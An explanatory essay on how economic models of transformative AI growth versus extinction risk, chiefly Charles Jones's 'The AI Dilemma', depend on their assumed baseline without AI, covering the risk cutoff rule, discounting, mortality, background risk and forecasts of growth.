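# What Happens Without AI? The Counterfactual Baseline in Models of AI Growth versus Extinction Risk

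## What is a counterfactual baseline, and why does a growth-versus-risk model need one?

In a small literature, economists and philosophers weigh the possible gains from advanced artificial intelligence against the chance that it causes human extinction. The gains come mostly from *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can change the growth rate of the whole economy, not just of particular industries. Such AI could make people many times richer within decades and speed up medical progress. Most of these writers are concerned that people could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than humans and have different goals.

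To judge whether the gains from transformative AI justify the danger, a modeller needs to compare the future with it to one in which nobody builds it or somebody builds it later. That second future is the *counterfactual baseline*. Most of the papers describe it briefly, often with just a growth rate and a death rate, but the result depends on it as much as on any assumption about AI.

Government economists have long used baselines. In its guidelines for analysing regulations, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline as the "best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation" and warns that the choice of baseline can have a "profound influence" on the results. The effect of a rule is the difference between the projected futures with and without it. Current conditions can't serve as the baseline because population, technology and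 prices would keep changing without the rule. A baseline for transformative AI covers the whole economy and, in several of the models, all of the future, whereas one for an emissions rule covers only some markets and pollutants.

### The decision rule

Economists usually put the choice to a *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who picks the policy with the highest expected welfare, much as a parent might settle a household budget with every member in mind. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gave the planner's rule in a simple form. (The journal version is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.) Let δ be the one-time chance that using AI kills everyone, and let extinction count as zero welfare. The planner uses AI if

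(1 − δ) × welfare of the AI future > welfare of the baseline.

The *risk cutoff* is the value of δ at which the two sides are equal:

risk cutoff = 1 − (welfare of the baseline ÷ welfare of the AI future).

Suppose the AI future is worth 100 on some scale. If the baseline is worth 95, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 5%. If the baseline is worth 70, the cutoff is 30%. A planner who thinks the risk is 10% gives AI an expected value of 90, so the planner rejects it in the first case and accepts it in the second, even though its benefits and dangers are the same in both.

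A later paper, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Changing the baseline from 95 to 70 would flip the verdict for somebody who holds the 10% estimate.

The cutoff for acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of the two futures' values, so doubling both values doesn't change it. If the baseline is the better future, no risk is acceptable.

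### How the models measure welfare

The numbers 95 and 70 have to come from somewhere, and a handful of standard ideas supply them.

*Utility* is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption. It rises more slowly as people get richer. In a 2024 article from Stanford's business school, which the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reposted as *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones explains that an extra thousand dollars is worth a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one. How quickly the value falls is a separate assumption. Under one common assumption, logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so growth can add wellbeing without limit.

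*Bounded utility* is the assumption that there is a limit to how much value people can get from consumption. A hungry person, for example, gains a great deal from the first plate of food, less from the second, and very little once full. Tom Houlden's plain-language account of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), describes a setting in which a year of average American life today has a value of 6 and the ceiling is 7. Doubling today's consumption raises the value to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. Even infinite wealth raises it only to 7, a gain of one sixth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year doubles consumption in about 35 years, so it covers half the distance to the ceiling without AI. This is the main reason the baseline's growth rate matters so much when utility is bounded.

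In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner prefer the bounded utility function, noting that most estimates of individuals' aversion to risk imply a ceiling on utility. They caution that the heads of AI companies and governments, who really decide, may be far more tolerant of risk than the average person, and that an unbounded utility function may describe their choices better.

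The *value of a life-year* is what a year of life is worth, as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. People reveal it when they pay for safety. A driver who spends $1,000 on a feature that cuts the chance of a fatal crash by one in ten thousand is acting as if a life were worth $10 million, which is roughly the figure US agencies use. Jones spreads $10 million over 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year, then divides by yearly consumption of about $40,000 to get a multiple of about 6. The result depends on the consumption figure. In the 2025 paper Jones puts consumption at $56,000, and the same division gives about 4.5. A higher multiple means survival is worth more relative to money, so a planner will accept less risk for the sake of growth.

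*Discounting* means giving less weight to welfare the further off it is, as most people do when they would rather have £100 now than £100 next year. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, as of February 2026, sets a rate of 3.5% a year, at which £100 of benefit in 30 years counts as about £36 today. (HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* reports that the department has also published an independent review of the rate.) The 3.5% has three parts:

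- 0.5% for plain impatience
- 1% for catastrophic risk, which the UK government describes as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out
- 2% because people in future will probably be richer and will gain less from an extra pound

The last two are assumptions about the baseline: how fast the economy grows, and how likely it is that a catastrophe destroys it. Anyone who uses the 3.5% in an AI model also adopts these assumptions, and may count growth twice, because these models already account for rising wealth through the utility function. Jones therefore uses a lower rate, the *effective discount rate*, which combines impatience, births and deaths. In Jones's main case without AI, it is 2% a year. At that rate, one unit of welfare a year for ever is worth 50 units today, compared with 100 at a rate of 1%.

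A *hazard rate* is the chance that something happens in a given period, provided it has not happened yet. An example is the chance that a car battery dies this month if it was still working last month. Small hazards add up over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a catastrophe with a hazard of 1% a month, which has about an 11% chance of happening within a year. The chance is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can only happen once. Mortality can also be described as a hazard rate. If 1% of people at every age died each year, the average life would last 100 years.

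Gan also distinguishes *state risk*, which builds up with time spent in a situation, from *transition risk*, which is incurred once, by moving to a new situation. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On a mountain, each extra night at altitude adds state risk, and each stretch of climbing carries transition risk, however slowly the climber takes it. The δ in the decision rule is a transition risk. Pandemics and nuclear war are state risks, which are present for as long as the baseline lasts.

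### Whose welfare counts

The EPA uses the term "standing" for the question of whose welfare a policy analysis should count. Its most inclusive answer is everyone the policy may affect, wherever or whenever they live. Models of AI risk differ in whether they count future generations, and this choice can change the result more than any assumed growth rate.

Suppose the planner counts only people now alive. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for the sake of analysis and leaves the wider one for later work. In his simplest case, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years. The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. It is that high because everyone the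 planner counts dies in the baseline, most of them within a few decades.

Now suppose the planner counts everyone who will ever live. As an invented example, say that both futures have 8 billion people alive at any one time for 10,000 years. Each future then contains 80 trillion years of life. Longer lives add nothing to that total, since one person who lives for 1,400 years takes the place of many who live for 80. A planner who only added up life-years would therefore accept no risk in exchange for longer lives. To justify any risk, AI would have to make those years better or allow more people to be alive at once.

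Most of the economic models fall between these two. The planner in Jones's 2023 paper counts future people but discounts them. At an effective rate of 2%, everything more than a century away accounts for about 13% of the value of a steady future. The 2025 paper starts from a "selfish" calculation, in which people value only their own remaining lives, and adds future generations as an option. Growiec and Prettner compare a planner who cares about total welfare with one who cares about average welfare, and show that when the population grows steadily, switching between the two has the same effect as changing the discount rate.

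Jones notes that the planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Many people would say extinction is worse, and if they are right, the cutoffs should be lower.

### What a baseline has to fix

A modeller who writes down a baseline makes five choices, sometimes without comment.

| Choice | Assumptions in use | What happens if it changes |
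|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Jones: 2% a year. Growiec and Prettner: 1.75% | Faster growth without AI leaves less for AI to add |
| Medicine and mortality | Jones: 1% of people die each year. Bostrom's simplest case: 40 years left for the average person | If medicine advances anyway, AI adds fewer years of life |
| Population | Jones: constant birth and death rates | More people in future means more to lose from extinction |
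| Background risk (existential risk from sources other than AI) | Growiec and Prettner: none | A baseline with dangers that AI could remove is worth less |
| AI later, or never | Jones's 2023 rule and Bostrom's simplest case: never | A baseline that still gets AI, only later, is worth more |

A small change to the baseline can have a large effect on a model's result. Houlden took a version of Jones's model in which society runs AI for a limited period and has no growth at any other time, and added 2% growth outside that period. In one case, this reduced the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With several other settings, the change was modest.

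The authors disagree most openly about background risk. The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner object that a growing literature studies the trade-off in settings "where stagnation is perfectly safe". In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they argue that if dangerous technology already exists, further development can also lower risk, because it brings protective technology sooner and makes societies rich enough to pay for safety. Bostrom makes a similar complaint and compares the choice to risky heart surgery, where a patient who refuses the operation still has heart disease.

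The surgical patient could also wait for a better surgeon, which is why it matters whether the baseline is "later" or "never". In the earlier example, the AI future is worth 100 and the baseline 70. If using AI now carries a 20% risk, expected welfare is 80, so the planner goes ahead. But if waiting ten years would cut the risk to 10%, and the lost years would reduce the worth of the AI future to 95, waiting is worth 85.5. Using AI now is therefore better than never using it but worse than using it later.

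### The cost of caution

The same five choices determine how much welfare is lost by being careful, because that loss is the gap between two paths. In the example, a permanent ban gives up 30 points of welfare if AI would have gone well, and a ten-year delay gives up 5. People who argue over whether a pause would lose much welfare may agree entirely about AI and disagree only about what follows the pause.

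How the gap is measured also matters. Gan starts from a path on which a laboratory develops AI at full speed and asks what customers lose if the laboratory first spends time on safety research. In Gan's main scenario, under a policy that delays each advance by no more than a year, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The inputs are one forecasting group's judgments, and Gan does not combine the lost services and the avoided risk into a single figure. Houlden does so for a six-month pause, with results ranging from a loss of around 0.4% of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27%. The pause is worthwhile only if utility flattens slowly and either the planner is patient or the pause makes AI a good deal safer.

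Medical progress can change the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence as much as anything about AI can. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could then expect to survive a 50-year wait, which would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of under ten years does now.

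## What does the best-known model assume happens without AI?

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, the best-known attempt to quantify this comparison, contains two models with different baselines. In the first, the economy without AI never grows again. In the second, it grows by 2% a year forever while 1% of people die each year.

Some of the numbers in *The AI Dilemma* changed between the 2023 working paper and the version published in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The formulas and cutoffs below come from the working paper, which has simpler algebra.

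### The first model: an economy that stands still

Suppose a society can switch on a powerful AI, run it for T years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g. Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Each year of running the AI also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. (In this model δ is a hazard rate. In the second model the same letter stands for a one-time risk.) After T years:

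consumption per person = c = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance that humanity has survived = e^(−δT)

Here c₀ is consumption today, and e is the constant, about 2.718, that mathematicians use for continuous growth.

To keep the problem simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk from AI arrive on the first day. If society survives, everyone consumes the amount c every year from then on, with no further growth. If the planner chooses not to use AI (T = 0), consumption stays at c₀ forever, so the baseline is permanent stagnation at today's living standards.

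The planner then has to decide how long to run the AI. One more year brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The term u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The planner should carry on until the cost of another year has risen to match the gain:

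δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 6 in the United States today. If AI adds 10 percentage points of growth for each percentage point of extinction risk, society should run it until v(c) reaches 10. People value their lives more highly as they get richer, so v(c) eventually reaches that level.

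How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has zero utility. When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility. Jones measures consumption in units of today's US average and picks ū so that v equals 6 at that level. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7 of today's level, an increase of 57%. Under log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to reach 10.

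| γ | Best time to run AI at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Best time at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | 0 |

Jones calls the two risk levels "completely made up", and the result depends heavily on them. At 2% a year the ratio g/δ is 5, below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The threshold is an annual risk of about 1.7%, where g/δ equals 6.

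The one-in-three gamble in the top row has drawn the most attention, but its expected benefit is smaller than it seems. Log utility rises from 6 to 10 as consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of survival is 67%, so expected utility is about 6.7. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to raise expected utility by roughly 12% over a world that stays exactly as rich as it is now. A better baseline could easily eliminate that gain, and Houlden's added growth does shorten the best running time.

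The starting level of consumption matters too. A society may be rich enough without AI to refuse any risk, according to the summary of Jones's lecture on the model at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton series. With γ = 2 and an annual risk of 1%, Jones's formula puts that level at about $63,000 of consumption per person, 57% above the paper's figure of $40,000 for today's US average. At an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, consumption would reach that level in about 23 years, and by the same formula the country would then refuse the AI.

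For people with half the average US consumption, the formula gives a life-year a value of 2.5. Under the rule, they would run the AI for about five years even at a 2% annual risk, with a total chance of extinction of around 10%. Jones concludes that, in general, poor people would be more willing than rich people to take such gambles. But no country could take the gamble alone, because extinction in the model would kill everyone.

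### The second model: 2% growth and 1% mortality for ever

Unlike the first model, the second lets consumption and population change over time. The planner chooses either to use AI from today onwards or never to use it. AI raises the growth rate and may lower the death rate, but it kills everyone with probability δ at the moment of adoption.

| Symbol | Meaning | Jones's value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | How fast extra consumption loses value | 1.01, 2 or 3 |
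| v | Value of a life-year today, as a multiple of consumption | 6 |
| g₀ | Growth of consumption per person without AI | 2% a year |
| g_AI | Growth with AI | 10% a year, or infinite |
| m₀ | Death rate without AI | 1% a year |
| m_AI | Death rate with AI | 1% or 0.5% a year |
| ρ − b | Impatience (ρ) minus the birth rate (b) | 1% a year |
| r = ρ − b + m | Effective discount rate | 2% a year without AI |
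| δ* | Risk cutoff | The result |

Births and deaths appear in the discount rate because the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive. If the population grows by 1% a year, next year's total is 1% bigger, which offsets a percentage point of impatience. Deaths shrink the total, which raises the discount rate.

Jones gets total welfare by adding up each year's utility, multiplied by that year's population and shrunk by the discount rate. With today's population and consumption both set to 1, the sum comes to

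U(g, m) = ū/r − [1/(γ−1)] × [1/(r + (γ−1)g)]

The first term is the value of the future if everyone lived at the utility ceiling from today onwards. The second is the value lost because people live below it. Growth brings people closer to the ceiling over time, so faster growth makes the second term smaller.

In this notation, the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand for γ = 2, where the ceiling ū is 7 and r is 2%:

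- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI and 10% growth: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- With an immediate *singularity*, which Jones defines as infinite consumption: 350 − 0 = 350

The cutoff for 10% growth is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. For a singularity, it is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Infinite wealth justifies only about two more percentage points of risk because it leads to the same ceiling, a little sooner. In the article that Stanford's SIEPR reposted, Jones describes 10% growth as "just as good as a singularity".

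For a singularity that leaves the death rate unchanged, the formula simplifies. AI removes the whole shortfall, so the cutoff is the baseline's shortfall as a share of the ceiling (25/350 in the example). Since ū equals v + 1/(γ−1), that share is

δ* = [1 / (1 + (γ−1)v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)]

The first bracket is how far people are below the ceiling today, as a share of the ceiling. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the ceiling is 7 and the bracket is 1/7. The second bracket is the share of that gap that ordinary growth does not close, in discounted terms. With g₀ and r both at 2%, it is 1/2. Multiplying the two gives a cutoff of 1/14, or 7.1%. For γ = 3, the brackets are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff is 2.6%.

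In the formula, a higher growth rate without AI lowers the cutoff, as does a higher value of life today. A higher discount rate raises the cutoff because the benefits of ordinary growth lie mostly in the future and so count for less.

These are Jones's cutoffs for all the cases in the 2023 paper:

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity, same death rate | Singularity, half the death rate |
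|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The top row is close to log utility. Utility still has a ceiling at γ = 1.01, but the ceiling is 106, compared with a value of 6 today, so 2% growth closes little of the gap and a singularity is worth almost any risk. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner later found the same divide in a different model, where a planner gives up caution only if utility has no ceiling.

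In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones gives lower cutoffs for γ of 2 or 3, at 2% or less when AI only speeds up growth and about 25% when it also halves the death rate. The cutoffs may have fallen because the model changed. Houlden's 2024 summary of a revised draft describes one discount rate for a person's own future and a separate one for later generations. A planner who discounts later generations less would accept less risk for growth alone.

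### Halving the death rate

Lowering only the death rate in the AI future, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29.0%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, whereas an extra year of life is worth another year.

Most of the 29% cutoff comes from the lower death rate. Halving the death rate to 0.5% lowers the discount rate r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the present value of a constant flow of welfare from 50 years' worth to 67. That alone would justify a 25% risk. In the full formula, halving the death rate while growth stays at 2% gives a cutoff of 25.8%, and raising growth to 10% as well adds only about three points. Most of the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on assuming that, without AI, people would go on dying at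 today's rate.

The death rate m enters the formula only through r = ρ − b + m, so cutting the death rate by half a percentage point has exactly the same effect as raising the birth rate by half a percentage point. An AI that did nothing for anybody's health but raised the birth rate by that much would give the same cutoff of 29%. Jones describes the gain as people living for 200 years, but in the formula a larger population with ordinary lifespans counts as just as good. Someone who wants AI so that they or their parents can live longer has a different reason from Jones's planner, even if the two arrive at similar numbers.

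### Why the discount rate cancels in one model and not the other

In the first model, expected welfare is e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ, where N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. Neither N nor ρ affects the best choice of T. Doubling the population would double both the number of people who enjoy the growth and the number who would die in a catastrophe. A more patient planner puts proportionally more weight on both the future gains and the future that extinction would destroy. According to the summary from Markus' Academy, the intuition is to run the AI until the value of the lost lives exceeds the gain from growth.

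This works because the yearly flow is constant in each future. The value of each future is its yearly flow multiplied by the same factor, N/ρ, which cancels when the planner compares them.

In the second model, today's population still cancels because it multiplies welfare on both sides, but the discount rate and population growth do not. The baseline starts at today's living standards and climbs slowly towards the ceiling, while a singularity reaches it immediately. How much the slow climb matters depends on how heavily the planner discounts the later years, when people without AI are nearly as well off as people with it. If AI lowers the death rate, population grows faster in the future with AI, so the two futures no longer share a discount rate.

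If growth without AI is set to zero in the simplified formula, the second bracket equals 1 for any r, so the discount rate again drops out. For γ = 2, the cutoff would then be 1/7, or 14.3%, however patient the planner is.

That bears on one of the paper's better-known conclusions. Jones shows that as the effective discount rate falls to zero, the cutoff for a singularity without health benefits falls to zero too. This happens because the baseline keeps growing. Given enough time, people without AI also reach the ceiling, so a planner who doesn't mind waiting gains almost nothing from getting there early. Houlden gives much the same explanation, that later generations are richer even without AI, so lowering the discount rate raises the value of the baseline more than that of the AI future. Jones's own explanation is that an infinite future is at stake, but that is also true when the baseline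 is stagnant, and there the cutoff stays at 14.3%.

Patience has the opposite effect once AI reduces deaths. To show this, Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. The figure can be negative because births can outpace impatience. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI but only 0.05% with AI and half the death rate. The cutoffs for a singularity become:

| γ | Same death rate | Half the death rate |
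|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 91.0% |

A patient planner with γ = 2 would accept an extinction risk of no more than 3% in exchange for infinite wealth, but a 91% risk if the death rate were also halved.

The second number, 91%, is suspect. Dividing 0.05% by 0.55% gives 1/11, so a steady flow of welfare is worth eleven times as much in the AI future, and this alone gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. The ratio is so large because ρ − b is −0.45%, just short of −0.5%, the point at which welfare with AI becomes infinite and any risk short of certain extinction looks acceptable. If ρ − b is zero instead, still a fairly patient assumption, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 52%. The 91% also assumes that AI makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year forever, which would make it about twelve times as large as in the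 baseline after 500 years.

Jones anticipates part of this objection, that a constant birth rate turns longer lives into permanently faster population growth. The paper answers with an example in which a fixed number of people is born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling the length of life then doubles the number of people alive, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that the assumption about births is not important. That's fair in that 50% is still an enormous risk, but it is far below 91%, and the result still relies on the longer-lived world holding twice as many people.

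### What Jones leaves out of the future without AI

Neither model includes pandemics, wars or other disasters, so humanity is certain to survive forever without AI. Houlden points out that a modeller could treat part of the discount rate as background risk, because a 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes affects the calculation in the same way as discounting by an extra 1%. This works if the danger is the same with and without AI. Adding such a danger would change nothing in the first model, where the discount rate cancels, and would raise the singularity cutoff a little in the second. The method doesn't work if AI would make pandemics or wars more or less likely, because the two futures would then need different rates. Jones mentions an earlier paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety, but includes nothing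 like it in either model.

The model also assumes no medical progress without AI, so in the second baseline people are about seven times richer after a century of 2% growth but still die at the same rate as today. This is odd given Jones's own argument that health matters more as people get richer. The paper cites earlier work in which he argued that a society might do well to redirect its innovation towards saving lives as it grows richer. If people without AI did that, the gap in death rates that produces the 29% cutoff would be smaller.

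The third omission, which Jones acknowledges, is the possibility that AI comes later. The paper's conclusion accepts that investment in safety may lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay AI until it does. Jones writes that calculations like these apply once the risk can fall no further. The cutoffs therefore suit a planner who has nothing more to gain by waiting, but allow too much risk for one who does. In the 2025 model of safety spending, AI-driven growth arrives whatever the planner does, so that model includes no future without AI.

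The other omission Jones names is the common feeling that a chance of extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths. He does not list background risk, medical progress or existing AI as omissions.

Jones opens the paper by saying that recent advances in AI, such as those in protein folding and speech recognition, will surely raise living standards in the coming years. Yet in the model, growth without AI continues at 2%, and Jones does not say whether that 2% includes these gains, whether they would add to it, or whether the planner gives them up by rejecting AI.

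US growth stayed at about 2% a year through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) suggests that growth may never have sped up because these inventions were only keeping it from slowing down. On the most pessimistic view, AI is just the latest of them. Growth without AI would then be slower than 2%, and the model's cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk would be too low. If today's AI instead adds to growth and keeps spreading after the planner refuses anything stronger, the cutoffs would be too high.

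## How fast would the economy grow without transformative AI?

Jones assumes that without AI, real income per person would grow 2% a year forever, because it has grown at about that rate in the United States for 150 years. Few economic numbers have held steady for so long, so this is good evidence, but how well it predicts the next century depends on what has kept growth steady.

### A century and a half near 2%

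US GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, as Jones notes, which works out at 1.9% a year. A forecaster in 1900 who guessed 2% a year would have been about right for the whole century, despite knowing nothing of antibiotics, computers or the coming world wars. By the same reasoning, a modeller today doesn't need to know which inventions come next to forecast growth.

Growth has been less steady per hour worked. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025), at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, note that US output per hour has grown slowly since the early 1970s compared with the hundred years before. The exception was a surge from 1995 to 2004, which came mainly from the country's role in the global information technology industry. Output per person can keep rising while output per hour slows if a larger share of people work, but that share can't rise forever. In *The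 Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, expects the share of people over 16 who work or look for work to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036.

### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

The main reason to doubt that 2% growth will continue is that economies have had to put ever more effort into finding ideas just to sustain it. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

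This argument rests on semi-endogenous growth models, in which the stock of ideas, A, determines income per person. Everybody can use an idea at once, unlike a tractor, so a better seed or sorting algorithm raises the output of a million people as easily as the output of one.

Researchers add to the stock. In a year they find S × A^φ new ideas, where S is the number of researchers and φ (phi) measures how the existing stock affects their work. If φ is positive, old discoveries help people make new ones. If it is negative, people have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more work. The growth rate is the year's new ideas divided by the stock:

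growth = S × A^φ ÷ A = S ÷ A^(1−φ)

As long as φ is below 1, the bottom of that fraction rises as ideas pile up. A fixed number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth. To hold growth constant, the number of researchers has to rise as fast as the bottom of the fraction, which gives the long-run rule:

growth of income per person = growth in the number of researchers ÷ (1 − φ)

If 1 − φ were 2 (an invented value), income growth of 2% a year would require 4% more researchers every year, doubling their number about every 17 years. Jones uses the same logic to show how unusual 10% growth would be, since the number of researchers would have to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

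So the 150-year record comes from a period in which research effort kept growing. If the rule is right, a baseline of 2% growth forever requires research effort to keep growing at its old pace forever.

Automation can supply some of the growth. In the October 2025 slides, Jones adds a term to the numerator of the rule to account for machines taking over research tasks. When a machine takes over a task, people can concentrate on the tasks that remain, so the same number of researchers gets more done. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the boost to growth is constant too. Automation has been going on for as long as growth has been recorded, so the historical 2% already includes this boost.

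In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measured how much past automation mattered in important US industries. They found that machine productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. A baseline without AI therefore needs an assumption about ordinary automation. If a ban on transformative AI also stopped research software and robots from improving, growth would probably fall below 2%, because the economy would lose a source of growth it has had since the nineteenth century. If the ban applied only to systems far beyond today's, most of that automation could continue.

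### What a falling population does to growth

If the population keeps shrinking, the rule implies that living standards level off while the population falls towards zero. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, but Jones (2022) points out in *The End of Economic Growth?* that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep a population constant without immigration.

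This is because each generation of researchers is smaller than the last. If their number falls by 1% a year, all future research will add up to about 100 times this year's amount. A finite amount of research can produce only a finite number of ideas.

In the invented example, 1 − φ equals 2, growth starts at 2% and the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year. Income per person would then approach a limit of about 2.2 times today's level. After a century, it would have reached 1.9 times today's level, compared with more than seven times under steady 2% growth. If the number of researchers stayed constant instead, income would be 2.2 times today's level after a century and would keep rising without a limit, but ever more slowly.

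An article from Stanford's business school describes two paths in Jones's paper. In the "Expanding Cosmos", population and living standards both keep growing. In the "Empty Planet", a name Jones took from a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson, population falls and living standards stagnate. In slides presenting the paper, Jones (2022) describes the conventional view as a population that settles at 8 or 10 billion. This falls between the two paths and matches the case of a constant number of researchers, where growth keeps slowing but never quite stops.

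The result depends on research effort falling along with population, which might not happen for a long time, because countries can put a larger share of their people into research and more countries can start contributing. Automation could also offset a fall in the number of researchers. In the invented example, if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year while machines raise the productivity of those who remain by 3% a year, effective research effort grows by 2% a year and income by 1%. Jones's paper is strong evidence against assuming 2% growth forever, but weaker evidence about the next 30 or 50 years.

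### What forecasters expect

CBO expects total US GDP to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Jones's 2% is growth per person, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If the US population grows at all, CBO's forecast implies that income per person will grow by less than 1.8% a year.

CBO builds its long-run forecast from the size of the potential labour force and the output each member can sustainably produce (CBO, 2025). An ageing population and lower immigration limit the number of workers, and output per worker grows more slowly in the 2030s than in the late 2020s. CBO's estimate of potential growth therefore falls from 2.1% a year in 2026–2030 to 1.8% in 2031–2036.

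These numbers are quite uncertain. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. It gives the same odds that GDP, not adjusted for inflation, will grow by between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Part of that 2.4-point spread is uncertainty about prices, but it still suggests that a ten-year average could easily be off by half a point or more. Official forecasters also disagree. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, contrasts CBO's 1.8% with the Trump administration's 3.0%.

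Most people who would die in an extinction live outside the United States, so a world forecast may suit these models better than a US one. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined a survey of experts with a statistical model. Their median for growth in world GDP per person between 2010 and 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so 1% and 3.2% are both well within the range. Poor countries can grow quickly for decades by adopting ideas that rich countries already use, which is a reason to expect the world to grow faster than the US for a while even if new ideas become scarce.

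### Forecasts that already include AI

A modeller in 2026 can't look up a forecast for an economy without AI, because measured growth already includes AI spending and official projections include the use of AI.

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen estimated that investment in software, data centres, power infrastructure and computing equipment for AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points, or about a third of that growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

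The contribution would have been larger if the US had made more of the equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign server, the purchase adds to investment and subtracts the same amount through imports. Net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 points off growth in that quarter. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found the same pattern in the first three quarters of 2025, when AI and IT investment greatly increased demand but contributed less to GDP growth after subtracting imports. In a world baseline, imports cancel out because the servers count towards GDP in the countries that make them. AI spending therefore probably raises world growth by more than the American figures suggest.

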